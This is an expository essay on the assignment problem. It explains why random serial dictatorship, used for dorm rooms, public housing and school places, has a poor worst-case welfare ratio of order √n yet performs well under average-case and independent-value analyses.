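# Why Mechanisms with Poor Worst-Case Guarantees Can Perform Well in Practice

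## The assignment problem and the ways of scoring a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule, such as an auction, voting rule or school lottery, that maps participants' reported preferences to an outcome, possibly at random. Economists and computer scientists often grade a mechanism by its worst-case guarantee, meaning how close it stays to the best achievable result under the least favorable preferences participants could have. Some mechanisms in everyday use have very poor guarantees. The standard example comes from the assignment problem, in which n people divide n items, one each, without payments. The items might be dormitory rooms, school places or hospital jobs. The problem goes back to a 1979 paper by Hylland and Zeckhauser. Economists tend to call it house allocation, and computer scientists call it one-sided matching because only the people have preferences.

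A common solution is random priority, also known as random serial dictatorship. The organiser puts the participants in a uniformly random order, and each in turn takes their favourite remaining item. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2024) suspects that operators like the mechanism because it works like a queue and because a layperson would probably come up with it unaided.

The best-known use of random serial dictatorship is in student housing. In *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) count it among the most common ways of assigning dormitory rooms. At the University of Pennsylvania, returning students receive random time slots for choosing a room, and The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reported complaints that too few good rooms remain for students with late slots. Universities often modify the mechanism. According to Columbia Housing's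 *Point Values, Lottery Numbers & Selection Appointments*, Columbia randomizes only within bands set by class year, so seniors generally choose before juniors. Harvard, Duke and several others have let existing tenants decide before the lottery whether to keep their rooms. Sönmez points out that the mechanism then loses some of its good properties, since anyone who gives up a room to enter the lottery risks ending up with a worse one.

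A larger case is public housing in Singapore, where a computer ballot sets the order in which applicants book flats (HDB, *Frequently Asked Questions on Sales Exercises*). The Ministry of National Development (2022) explained that quotas and priority schemes affect who is shortlisted, but that shortlisted applicants then get random places in the queue.

The textbook case for school places is New York City, which used to hold a supplementary round for high school applicants who got no place in the main round. *Lotteries in Student Assignment* (Pathak and Sethuraman, 2010) puts their number at over 8,000, a little more than a tenth of all applicants. These students ranked the schools with unfilled seats, and no student had priority over another. City officials thought a separate lottery at each school would be fairer than a single lottery for everyone. Pathak and Sethuraman proved that, once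 students can trade the priorities they win, both designs produce the same assignment probabilities as random priority. The city has since abolished the round (Chalkbeat, *Goodbye round two applications, hello waitlists*, 2019). Amsterdam adopted something close to random priority in 2016, when it began giving each pupil a single lottery number for all schools (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, *Eerste analyse matching en loting voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2016*, 2016).

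Random priority is used less often to assign jobs. *Assigning Israeli medical graduates to internships* describes how graduates once gathered in an auditorium to choose among 23 hospitals, in an order set by drawing ID numbers from a hat. A new system replaced that lottery in 2014. *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms* (Deng, Gao and Zhang, 2017) gives workers' shifts and doctors' appointments as other examples of the assignment problem, but does not document the use of random priority for either.

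### Three people, three items

To see what can go wrong, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have to share items a, b and c, and value them as follows, where ε is a very small positive number.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 − ε | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | ε | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | ε | 0 |

Social welfare is the sum of the participants' utilities from the items they receive. The best assignment gives b to Ana, who values it almost as much as a, and gives a to Ben or Cleo. Its welfare is 2 − ε, or nearly 2.

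All three want a first and b second, so under random priority the first to choose takes a, the second takes b and the last gets c. If Ana chooses second, she gets b and welfare is 2 − ε. If she chooses first or last, b goes to someone who barely values it, and welfare is 1 + ε. Ana is equally likely to be in each position, so expected welfare is (4 + ε)/3, or about 4/3 when ε is small. The optimum is about 3/2 times as large.

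The loss arises because random priority is an ordinal mechanism, meaning that it uses only how participants rank the items, not how strongly they value them. The three rankings are identical, so they cannot be used to identify Ana as the person who can spare a. Assigning the items uniformly at random, without using preferences at all, would also achieve 4/3 here. The participants cannot recover the loss by trading afterwards either. If Ana holds a and Ben holds b, she would lose ε from a swap and he would gain 1 − ε, but without money he cannot compensate her.

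On this scale of values 3/2 is as bad as things get for three people, and no ordinal mechanism can guarantee better, as Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, showed. (They write the ratio the other way up, as 2/3.)

### Why not just compute the best assignment?

An organiser who knew everyone's true values could give b to Ana. But the organiser sees only reported values, which people would learn to exaggerate. Suppose Ana values b at 0.9 and Ben values it at 0.6. Everyone values a at 1 and c at 0, so total welfare is 1 plus the value of b to whoever receives it. A rule that maximizes reported welfare therefore gives b to whoever claims to value it most. Suppose it then assigns a and c to the other two by coin toss. If Ben reports honestly, he enters the coin toss, which has an expected value of 0.5. If he claims to value b at 0.95, he is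 certain to get it, and it is worth 0.6 to him. Ana's expected value then drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and true welfare falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Her best reply is to claim 0.99, and as the exaggeration continues, the reports reveal little about true values.

A mechanism is truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. For randomized mechanisms, gain means a gain in expected utility. Random priority is truthful because a participant's report doesn't affect their place in the order or which items are left when their turn comes. The report only determines which of those items they take, and a truthful report gets them their favourite. Truthfulness spares participants from guessing what others will report, and it lets an analyst treat reported preferences as the real ones when computing welfare. Policymakers care about it too. Sönmez says that concerns about incentives, rather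 than welfare calculations, drove the school-choice reforms he worked on.

Truthful mechanisms can make some use of how strongly people prefer one item to another. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example for three people in which the first person in the random order states a value α for their second choice, on a scale where the favourite is worth 1 and the least liked item 0. That person then gets the favourite with probability (6 − 2α³)/8, the second choice with probability (1 + 3α²)/8, and the least liked item otherwise. The other two choose as usual. Someone whose true value is α but who reports x has an expected value of (6 − 2x³ + α(1 + 3x²))/8. The derivative with respect to x is 6x(α − x)/8, so the expected value is highest when they report truthfully, at x = α. The worst possible ratio for three people falls from 1.5 to about 1.43. The gain is modest, and the first person now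 misses their favourite a quarter of the time even if they value nothing else.

Truthfulness also doesn't guarantee fairness. Random priority treats everyone alike, yet Connor and colleagues proved that a participant's expected value for another's randomly assigned item can be up to √2 times the expected value of their own.

### Putting utilities on one scale

Adding Ana's utility to Ben's requires a common unit, which the usual theory of choice under risk does not supply. In that theory, founded by von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person's utilities describe their choices among lotteries. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by a thousand would describe the same choices, but it would let her dominate any sum.

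Researchers therefore rescale everyone's values first. With unit-range values, as in the table above, each participant's favourite item is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. With unit-sum values, each participant's values add up to 1. As ε shrinks, Ana's unit-sum values approach (½, ½, 0), while Ben's and Cleo's approach (1, 0, 0). In the limit, the optimum is 1.5 and random priority achieves 1, so the ratio is again 3/2. The unit-range and unit-sum ratios differ on some inputs, because unit-sum gives less weight to a person who likes many items.

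A pure lottery gives each person each item with probability 1/n, so it always achieves at least 1/n of the optimum. Without rescaling, one person may value an item a million times more than everyone else does, and no truthful mechanism can then guarantee much more than 1/n. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues concede that summing rescaled utilities is arguably a less natural objective than summing amounts of money. Unit-range scaling gives a room the same value for a student who is desperate for it as for one who mildly prefers it, as long as both rank it first, and every welfare ratio computed on that scale relies on this judgement.

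### The puzzle, and a precedent

A mechanism's approximation ratio on a given input is the optimal welfare divided by the mechanism's expected welfare, so it is at least 1, and lower is better. The worst-case ratio is the largest approximation ratio over all possible inputs. Random priority's worst-case ratio grows in proportion to √n, and no truthful mechanism's grows more slowly. In a round the size of New York's, √n is about 89. Even after accounting for the constant factor, a guarantee of that order rules out very little. Housing offices and school districts have nevertheless used random priority for decades, apparently without disaster, though wide use does not show that welfare is high.

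Computer scientists had met a similar puzzle in linear programming, the problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear constraints. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, solves it by moving from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow, improving the objective as it goes. In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which it grows exponentially, and other researchers soon found similar inputs for nearly every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner.

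Theorists first responded by averaging over random inputs, on which the simplex method is fast. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, objected that the linear programs people actually solve look little like random ones. They proposed a compromise, first presented in 2001. An adversary picks the worst input, and the analyst adds random noise of size σ to every number in it and measures the expected running time. This is worst-case analysis when σ is near zero, and it approaches an average over random inputs as σ grows and the noise swamps the original input. For a version of the simplex method, they proved that the expected time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. The bad inputs must therefore be isolated, and a user is unlikely to encounter one.

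Researchers still dispute how much this explains. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, accept the theorems but doubt that the noise resembles anything real. In most practical linear programs fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but the noise makes every entry non-zero. If the noise leaves the zeros alone, the 1972 construction still defeats at least one standard version of the method. Treating the entries as independent is also a problem. In one constraint of a real program, changing the coefficients independently by 0.1% left the old solution violating the constraint by 150% on average, so the coefficients evidently depended on one another, although they had looked arbitrary.

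### Four scores

Deng and colleagues extended the idea from running times to welfare. In the formulas below, A is the table of everyone's values, OPT(A) is the optimal welfare on that table, and W(A) is the mechanism's expected welfare. The expectation E is over the random choice of A, except in the last row, where it is over the noise.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | max over A of OPT(A) / W(A) |
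| Average-case ratio | E[ OPT(A) / W(A) ] |
| Ratio of expectations | E[ OPT(A) ] / E[ W(A) ] |
| Smoothed ratio | max over A of E[ OPT(A + σ‖A‖G) / W(A + σ‖A‖G) ] |

In the last row, G is a table of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ‖A‖ measures the overall size of the entries in A, so that the noise stays in proportion to the input. Deng and colleagues keep the values unit-range by leaving each person's 0 and 1 unchanged and confining the other values to the interval between them. They call a smoothed ratio constant if its bound depends on 1/σ but not on n. The average-case ratio and the ratio of expectations both require a stated distribution of inputs and can change with it.

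Those two averages can differ widely. Suppose two inputs are equally likely. On one, the optimum is 2 and the mechanism achieves 1; on the other, both figures are 100. The individual ratios are 2 and 1, so the average-case ratio is 1.5, while the ratio of expectations is 51/50.5, or about 1.01. If the mechanism instead achieves 2 out of 2 on the first input and 50 out of 100 on the second, the average-case ratio is still 1.5, but the ratio of expectations rises to 51/26, or about 1.96. The average-case ratio weights inputs only by their probability, whereas the ratio of expectations also gives more weight to inputs with higher optimal welfare.

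Which measure to use depends on the setting. The ratio of expectations is the standard in auction theory, and Deng and colleagues think it is right for online advertising auctions, which run every day. A company that runs thousands of auctions cares about its total, and good hours make up for bad ones. For a round like New York's supplementary one, held only once in a while, they prefer the average-case ratio, because it reflects how the mechanism does on the particular input that turns up. That seems only half right. Families in a one-off round face a single draw, and a mean can hide a small chance of a very bad result. For example, a mechanism with a ratio of 1 nine times in ten and 6 the tenth time also averages 1.5. Families would learn more from the probability of a bad ratio than from the average ratio.

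## The worst-case bound for random priority and the preferences that produce it

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that random priority has a worst-case ratio of order √n for both unit-range and unit-sum values. This means that the ratio stays between two fixed multiples of √n as n grows. No truthful mechanism has a worst-case ratio of lower order, and neither does any ordinal mechanism, truthful or not.

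### The common-ranking instance

Suppose 10,000 people all rank 10,000 items in the same order, with item 1 first and item 10,000 last. Person 1 values item 1 at 1 and everything else at about 0. Person 2 values items 1 and 2 at about 1, person 3 values items 1 to 3 at about 1, and so on up to person 100, who values the first 100 items at about 1. The other 9,900 people value only item 1. Tiny differences among the values near 1, and among those near 0, ensure that no one's ranking has ties.

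The best assignment gives item 1 to person 1, item 2 to person 2 and so on up to item 100. Its welfare is about 100, and no assignment can do better, because nobody wants the remaining items.

Under random priority, the first person to choose takes item 1, the second takes item 2, and so on, so each item goes to a random person. Item 1 always goes to someone who values it. Only 99 of the 10,000 people value item 2, 98 value item 3, and only person 100 values item 100. Expected welfare is therefore 1 + (99 + 98 + … + 1)/10,000, or about 1.5, and the ratio is about 67. In roughly three runs out of five, item 1 is the only item that goes to someone who values it.

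No other ordinal mechanism has a better worst-case guarantee. A mechanism is anonymous if people who submit the same report face the same chances. Here all the rankings are identical, so any anonymous ordinal mechanism amounts to the pure lottery. Favoring particular people doesn't improve the guarantee, because shuffling the names before running such a mechanism makes it anonymous without raising its worst-case ratio.

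A group somewhat larger than 100 gives a slightly worse ratio. With m people in the group, the optimum is m and random priority achieves about 1 + m²/2n. The ratio of the optimum to that peaks at about 71, when m is about √(2n), which is 141 here.

Unit-sum values rule out this input, since a person who likes 100 items can't value each of them at 1. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues instead used an input that, for n = 10,000, has 100 groups of 100 people. Everyone in a group submits the same ranking, with the group's own item on top. One person in each group puts nearly all their value on that item, while the other 99 spread theirs almost evenly over the 100 groups' items, at about 0.01 each. Under an anonymous ordinal mechanism, that one person has at most a 1% chance of getting the item. The 100 such people together contribute about 1 to the expected total value and everyone else adds at most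 about 1 more, while the optimum is about 100.

### Why no input is much worse

The rest of the proof has to cover every possible input. It starts by showing that values near 0 or 1 are the worst. Suppose some of a person's values lie in between, and all of these shift by the same amount x, up or down, without changing the ranking. An ordinal mechanism uses only rankings, so every assignment probability stays the same and expected welfare changes linearly with x. The welfare of the originally optimal assignment is also linear in x. The ratio of that welfare to the mechanism's expected welfare therefore rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant as x increases, so a shift in at least one direction doesn't lower it. If the shift makes another assignment optimal, the true ratio is even higher. Repeating this step moves every value close to 0 or 1 without lowering the ratio.

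In the three-person example, the ratio is only 1.09 when Ana values b at 0.6 and the other two value it at 0.4. Raising Ana's value to nearly 1 increases the ratio to 1.25, and then lowering the others' values to nearly 0 increases it to 1.5.

Once all values are extreme, optimal welfare is roughly k, the number of people who receive an item worth about 1 to them in the best assignment. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call one of these k people "good" while they are still waiting to choose and their item from the best assignment is still available. When a good person chooses, they add about 1 to welfare, because they take either that item or one they like at least as much. Each pick removes at most two good people, the person choosing and the person whose item they take. After l picks, at least k − 2l good people remain among the n − l still waiting, so the next pick adds at least (k − 2l)/(n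 − l) in expectation. Summed over the first k/2 picks, this lower bound is about k²/(4n).

That sum is tiny when k is small, but welfare is always at least 1 because the first person to choose gets their favorite. The ratio is at most the smaller of k and 4n/k, which is never more than 2√n, or 200 for 10,000 people. The looser rounding in the published proof gives a bound of 20√n, or 2,000.

Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2014), in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, independently found a sharper bound of √(e·n), or about 165. They averaged the damage from each pick instead of assuming the maximum. When good people are rare, the person choosing is nearly always bad, and a bad person's pick removes at most one good person. The total is then closer to k²/2n than to k²/4n.

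Their bound still has some slack for unit-range values. The proof credits the first pick with only k/n, although that pick is worth exactly 1. Correcting this, and keeping a slightly tighter line from the middle of the proof, gives random priority an expected welfare of at least

1 − k/n + k − n(1 − e^(−k/n)),

where k is now the optimal welfare on any input, whether or not the values are extreme. For small k this is about 1 + k²/2n, which is what random priority achieves on the common-ranking instance. So for 10,000 people the worst-case ratio is about 71, and a common-ranking instance with a group of 141 comes within about 1% of it.

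The formula also shows where a high ratio is possible.

| Optimal welfare, n = 10,000 | Welfare random priority guarantees | Ratio at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 67 |
| 141 | 2.0 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1,066 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 2.7 |

On a scale where a person's favorite is worth 1, ratios near 71 occur only when even the best assignment is worth about 0.014 per person, so the loss per person is also small. If the best assignment gives people half the value of their favorite on average, random priority loses at most a factor of 4.7. That is still a serious loss, but it doesn't grow with n.

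### What the bad inputs have in common

The loss in the common-ranking instance comes from combining identical rankings with very different intensities of preference. If everyone had identical values, all assignments would be equally good and the ratio would be 1.

Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011), in *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, studied a case without sharp differences in intensity, where value falls in equal steps from 1 for the first choice to 1/n for the last. When the person in position t chooses, at most t − 1 items are gone, so they get their t-th choice or better, worth at least 1 − (t − 1)/n. These minimum values add up to (n + 1)/2, and the optimum is at most n. Random priority therefore achieves at least half the optimum, whatever the rankings are.

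The loss also depends on how people rank items they barely value. In the common-ranking instance, the 9,900 people who want only item 1 rank items 2, 3 and 4 slightly above the rest, so they take those in sequence once item 1 is gone. Adamczyk and colleagues studied the case where every value is exactly 0 or 1 and people choose at random among items they like equally. In that case, random priority achieves at least a third of the optimum on every input. On the common-ranking instance that means at least 33 instead of 1.5, because people who miss item 1 now choose at random among all the remaining items. Small random noise in the near-zero values would spread them out in much the same way. But if indifferent people all break ties in the same order, the guarantee falls back to order √n.

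This makes the bad input look fragile, although real preferences could share some of its features. For example, students may all rank dormitory rooms by floor area, while only a few care much about getting more than the minimum. Whether their values are anywhere near as extreme is an empirical question.

### Why asking about intensity doesn't help

With three people, asking how strongly they value the items brought a modest gain. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that in large groups, no truthful mechanism can use this information to improve on the order √n.

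Their proof uses another bad input. With 10,000 people, there are 100 desirable items. Most people, the crowd, value item 1 at 1 and each of the other 99 desirable items at between 0.01 and 0.02. Each of those 99 items has one specialist, who values it at 1 and the other desirable items about as little as the crowd does. The best assignment gives every specialist their item and has a welfare of about 100.

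Suppose that person 57, the specialist for item 57, had the same values as the crowd. An anonymous mechanism would treat them like the roughly 9,900 others with those values. A crowd member's values for all the items add up to less than 4, so an equal share is worth at most about 0.0004. Person 57 could instead pose as the specialist and, if specialists get their item with probability p, receive an expected value of at least 0.01p. In a truthful mechanism, posing can't give person 57 more than reporting truthfully would, so p is at most about 4%. The same limit applies to all 99 specialists, including the genuine ones, which keeps total welfare to about 8. The ratio is then at least 12, and in general it is at least √n/16.

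The mechanism fails here even though the specialists report the information it needs. It cannot act on their reports because anyone in the crowd would gain by making the same report. For values anywhere between 0 and 1, Adamczyk and colleagues proved the stronger result that for any optimal welfare k, there are inputs on which no truthful mechanism achieves more than about k²/n. Random priority always achieves at least k²/(e·n), so for every k its guarantee is within a factor of e of the best any truthful mechanism can offer.

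Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020), in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way*, studied algorithms that start from everyone's ranking and then ask each person for their value for a few selected items. On the order of log² n questions per person are enough to keep the ratio below a constant. On the common-ranking instance, 14 questions per person would locate the point where their value drops from about 1 to about 0, because each answer halves the range in which that point can lie. The algorithms don't have to be truthful, and the guarantee assumes that people still report their true values, or at least values within a constant factor of them.

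These results separate two sources of loss that the √n theorem combines. The first is missing information, which causes loss even if everyone is honest. *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) shows that this loss remains even when values are drawn independently from a known distribution rather than chosen to be the worst case, because no ordinal mechanism can then guarantee a ratio below e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The second is the requirement of truthfulness, which causes loss even when people can report everything about their preferences.

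### Giving up truthfulness

An organiser could also use a mechanism that isn't truthful and accept that people will report strategically. Researchers usually analyze such a mechanism by looking for Nash equilibria, which are sets of reports where nobody can gain by changing only their own report. The price of anarchy is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, again on the worst input.

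The main alternative to random priority is probabilistic serial, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced in 2001. It treats each item as one unit of probability. Everyone collects shares of their favorite item at the same speed, and when an item runs out, the people collecting it move on to their favorite among those left. Collecting stops when each person's shares add up to 1, and these shares become their chances of getting each item in a lottery. People who rank the items honestly never prefer another person's chances to their own, but people can sometimes gain by misreporting. On the common-ranking instance, everyone collects the same share of each item, so the result is again the pure lottery, with a ratio of 67.

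Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2015) proved in *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* that the price of anarchy is of order √n for both random priority and probabilistic serial. Under probabilistic serial, n people collect at most tn units by time t, so the j-th item to run out lasts at least until time j/n. Anyone could instead start by collecting the item they receive in the best assignment. The item might then run out sooner, but it would still last at least a quarter of the original time. In equilibrium, each person must therefore do at least as well as they would from that quarter share. Adding this up over k valuable items gives a welfare of at least about k²/(8n), which leads to order √n in the same way as before.

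No other mechanism does better in the worst case when each person's values sum to 1. Suppose there are 10,000 items and 100 groups of 100 people. Everyone is almost indifferent among the items, but each group slightly prefers a different one. In any equilibrium, at least one person in each group has no more than a 1% chance of getting the group's preferred item. Now suppose that person in each group instead values the preferred item at 1 and everything else at 0. The same reports are still an equilibrium, because any change of report that raised the person's chance of getting the item would also have benefited them under their old values. Expected welfare is at most 3, while the optimum is at least 100.

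Deterministic mechanisms do much worse in the worst case. Suppose everyone has nearly equal values and the same ranking, and in equilibrium the mechanism gives item 1 to person 1, item 2 to person 2 and so on. Now suppose the values change so that everyone except person 1 cares only about the item ranked just above their own. They still cannot get it, because they already preferred it under the original values and would have taken it if they could. Total welfare is at most 2/n and the optimum is about n, so the ratio is at least about n²/2, or 50 million with 10,000 people.

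Both lower bounds assume unit-sum values. With unit-range values, Christodoulou and colleagues found that the price of anarchy of deterministic mechanisms is at least of order n, rather than n². For mechanisms in general, they proved only a lower bound of order n^(1/4), and only for approximate equilibria, in which people may pass up small gains. They left open whether some untruthful mechanism does better than order √n with unit-range values.

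### How the verdict changes with the measure

Probabilistic serial has a much better guarantee when welfare is measured as Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's expected utilities. Garg, Tao and Végh (2025) show in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* that, if people report their rankings honestly, it always comes within a factor of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n of the best possible Nash welfare. This factor is at most ln n + 1. For 10,000 people it is about 9.8, so no other lottery could multiply everyone's expected utility by more than that. Immorlica and colleagues had earlier found inputs on which another lottery multiplies everyone's expected utility by a factor of order ln n, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

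The proof again uses the fact that the t-th item to run out lasts until time t/n or later. A person who values that item at u has an expected utility of at least ut/n, so another assignment that gave them the item outright would raise their utility by a factor of at most n/t. The average of these bounds over all the people and items is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. The geometric mean of the improvements is therefore at most this sum, because a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean.

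The common-ranking instance shows why the two measures give different results. The assignment with a welfare of 100 gives item 1 to person 1 and leaves 9,900 people with almost nothing. Under the lottery, each of them had a one in 10,000 chance of getting the only item they wanted. Losing those chances barely lowers the sum of utilities but brings the geometric mean almost to zero. Random priority gives everyone the same chances as probabilistic serial on this input, so the same defense applies to it. Its worst-case envy ratio of √2 also doesn't grow with n. An organiser who mainly wants to leave nobody without a chance has little reason to worry about the figure of 71.

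### What the bound can be used for

The √n bound shows that random priority has a better worst-case guarantee than the pure lottery, which ties with it on the common-ranking instance but has a worst-case ratio of n. If everyone wants a different item and nothing else, random priority gives all 10,000 people their favorite, while the pure lottery achieves a welfare of 1. No truthful mechanism can improve on random priority's guarantee by more than a constant factor. Christodoulou and colleagues concluded that better guarantees may need assumptions about structure in people's preferences. The bound does not distinguish random priority from probabilistic serial, whose worst-case ratio is also of order √n.

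The worst-case bound is of little use as a forecast because it doesn't account for how often bad inputs occur. Someone with a table of a group's values can estimate the ratio directly. *Estimating the Expected Social Welfare and Cost of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Caragiannis and Homrighausen, 2024) shows that computing random priority's expected welfare exactly is #P-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. But simulating the mechanism with random orders and averaging the results works well. For n people, getting within a fraction ε of the true figure with high probability takes at most on the order of n/ε² runs, or about a million for 10,000 people and an error of 10%. The optimum is easy to compute from the same table. In practice, the table is hard to get because people don't report their values under random priority.

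## Average performance when values are drawn independently

The bad inputs for random priority require carefully arranged values. Deng and colleagues studied how the mechanism performs when values are random instead. In their model, each person has one item worth 1 and one worth 0, and their other n − 2 values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They proved that, for large n, the average-case ratio of random priority is at most 1 + e, or about 3.72. By comparison, the worst-case ratio for 10,000 people is about 71.

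### From 1 + e to 1/μ

The proof begins by comparing random priority with the pure lottery. A person has a k/n chance of being among the first k to choose. If they are among the first k, at most k − 1 items are gone, so they get one of their top k. So their chance of getting a top-k item is at least k/n for every k, and the pure lottery gives them a chance of k/n. Nobody therefore does worse under random priority than under the lottery, whatever the others want. For 10,000 people, the table has 100 million values, and random priority's welfare is at least 10,000 times the average value.

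Deng and colleagues then grouped the possible tables by how much welfare random priority achieves. Replacing every value v by 1 − v produces an equally likely table, so the average value is at least ½ with a probability of at least ½. In that case welfare is at least n/2, and since the optimum can't exceed n, the ratio is at most 2. Where welfare is between about n/5.4 and n/2, the ratio is at most 2e, or about 5.4. Where welfare is lower, the ratio could be as high as order √n, but such tables are so rare that they add almost nothing to the mean ratio. Giving the first two groups a probability of ½ each yields ½ × 2 + ½ × 2e = 1 + e.

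The middling tables account for most of the 3.72. The proof allows half of all tables to have a ratio of 5.4, even though the average of 100 million independent uniform values is almost always very close to ½.

Gao and Zhang (2019) removed this slack in *Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences*. They proved that when values are drawn independently from any single distribution between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the average-case ratio is at most 1/μ for large n. This bound is 2 for uniform values.

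The main tool is the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits the error from treating a sum of independent values as normally distributed. For 10,000 people with uniform values, the method sets a welfare threshold of about 4,999, and the chance of falling below it is no more than about 0.2%. Above the threshold, the ratio is at most 2.0005. Below it, the worst-case bound of 71 applies, which adds about 0.14 (0.2% of 71) to the mean. Both the 0.0005 and the 0.14 shrink to zero as the number of people grows.

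Gao and Zhang also covered independent values that each have their own distribution, so that some items can be more popular than others and some people harder to please. The average-case ratio still stays below a constant if, as n grows, the average of all the expected values stays above some fixed positive level and the sum of the variances grows faster than n. The requirement on the variances is weak because the sum includes almost n² of them. The requirement on the average matters more, since the average value in the common-ranking instance with 10,000 people is only about 0.00015.

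### A mechanism that ignores preferences passes the same test

These proofs use only the fact that random priority achieves at least the lottery's welfare. Deng and colleagues came close to making this point when they remarked that, with uniform values, the lottery's expected welfare is n/2 while the optimum is below n, so its ratio of expectations is less than 2. But they thought it unclear what the lottery's average-case ratio would be, since the mean of a ratio is harder to handle than a ratio of two means.

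The lottery's average-case ratio obeys the same 1/μ bound. Gao and Zhang's proof relies on a property specific to random priority in only one step, where it uses the √n bound to limit the effect of the rare bad tables. With 10,000 people, the lottery's ratio can reach 10,000, so if 0.2% of tables are bad, they could add as much as 20 to the average ratio. Gao and Zhang's estimate of how rare the bad tables are is therefore too rough for the lottery.

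Hoeffding's inequality gives a much better estimate. For N independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of its expected value by δ or more is at most e^(−2Nδ²). Here N is about 100 million, so the chance that the average of uniform values drops below 0.499 is at most about e^(−200). Even if the ratio were 10,000 on every table with an average below 0.499, those tables would add a negligible amount to the mean ratio. The lottery's average-case ratio for 10,000 people is therefore at most about 2.004. For other distributions with mean μ, the same steps give a bound that approaches 1/μ as the number of people grows. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't involve the variance, so Gao and Zhang's condition on variances is unnecessary.

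For any table of values between 0 and 1, welfare under either mechanism is at least n times the average value and the optimal welfare is at most n, so the ratio of optimal welfare to the mechanism's welfare is at most 1 divided by the average value. If people value an item at 0.3 on average, neither mechanism loses more than a factor of about 3.3, however the values are arranged and however much people's tastes agree. This bound doesn't depend on probability, and randomness is needed only to ensure that the average is near μ.

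The 1/μ theorem is reassuring for an organiser who believes that most items are worth a sizable fraction of the favorite. But a housing office would get the same guarantee by assigning rooms without asking students what they want, so the theorem gives it no reason to ask and can't explain what is good about random priority.

### The exact figure for uniform values

In the abstract of the journal version of *Beyond the worst-case analysis of random priority*, Deng, Gao and Zhang (2022) call the mechanism "nearly optimal" on average when values are independent. A bound of 2 would not justify that description, and a bound of 1/μ with a small μ would justify it even less. For uniform values, however, a short calculation shows that the description is right.

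It is easiest without rescaling, so suppose all n² values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. When a person's turn comes and m items are left, the earlier choosers' values have determined which items those are. These have nothing to do with the person's own values, which are still m independent uniform draws. The largest of m such draws is m/(m + 1) on average. The last person to choose therefore expects ½, the one before expects ⅔, and the first expects n/(n + 1). Expected welfare is the sum of these terms:

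½ + ⅔ + … + n/(n + 1) = n + 1 − H(n + 1)

where H(n + 1) is the harmonic number 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(n + 1).

For 100 people, random priority achieves an expected total value of about 95.8, against 50 for the lottery. If the cost of giving an item to a person is 1 minus its value to that person, the total value of an assignment is 100 minus its total cost, so the best assignment has the lowest cost. Mézard and Parisi predicted by a non-rigorous argument that the expected lowest cost approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, and *The zeta(2) limit in the random assignment problem* studies this limit. The best assignment is therefore worth about 98.4, and the ratio of expectations is about 1.03. For 10,000 people, random priority achieves about 9,991, the best assignment about 9,998 and the lottery 5,000.

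A result about computer memory leads to the same formula. In *An exact analysis of stable allocation*, Knuth studied people who each start with one item and trade until no group could do better by trading among themselves. He showed that, with random preferences, the ranks of the items people end up with follow the same distribution as the number of tries in uniform hashing. In this method of storing records, each record tries slots in random order until it finds an empty one. According to Manea, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez showed that this kind of trading is equivalent to random priority if the starting items are random. With m of n slots free, a record needs (n + 1)/(m + 1) tries on average. A person's s-th choice is worth 1 − s/(n + 1) on average, so the expected value is again m/(m + 1).

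People who choose late bear most of the shortfall. With 100 people, the total value under random priority is about 4.2 lower than if everyone received an item worth 1 to them, and the last ten to choose account for almost half of that difference.

Assuming uniform values makes mechanisms look good. With 100 items, a person's tenth choice is still worth about 0.9 on average, so anyone who gets one of their top ten counts as nearly satisfied. *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms* (2022) finds a similar effect when values fall in equal steps from 1 for the first choice to 0 for the last. If rankings are independent and random, welfare per person tends to 1 as the number of items grows, under both random priority and two versions of the Boston mechanism. In the Boston mechanism, everyone applies to their first choice and those turned down apply again in later rounds.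 The paper attributes the result to the scaling, which makes the first few choices almost equally valuable when there are many items. Because all three mechanisms approach the maximum, this measure is little help in judging any of them.

### Half the people get their favorite

The same paper contains a result that does separate random priority from the lottery, and it needs no assumption about how quickly values fall. If everyone's ranking is random and independent of the others, the k-th person to choose gets their s-th choice with probability

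C(n − s, k − s) / C(n, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The formula holds because the k − 1 items already taken are a random set, and the person gets their s-th choice exactly when that set includes their first s − 1 choices and leaves out the s-th.

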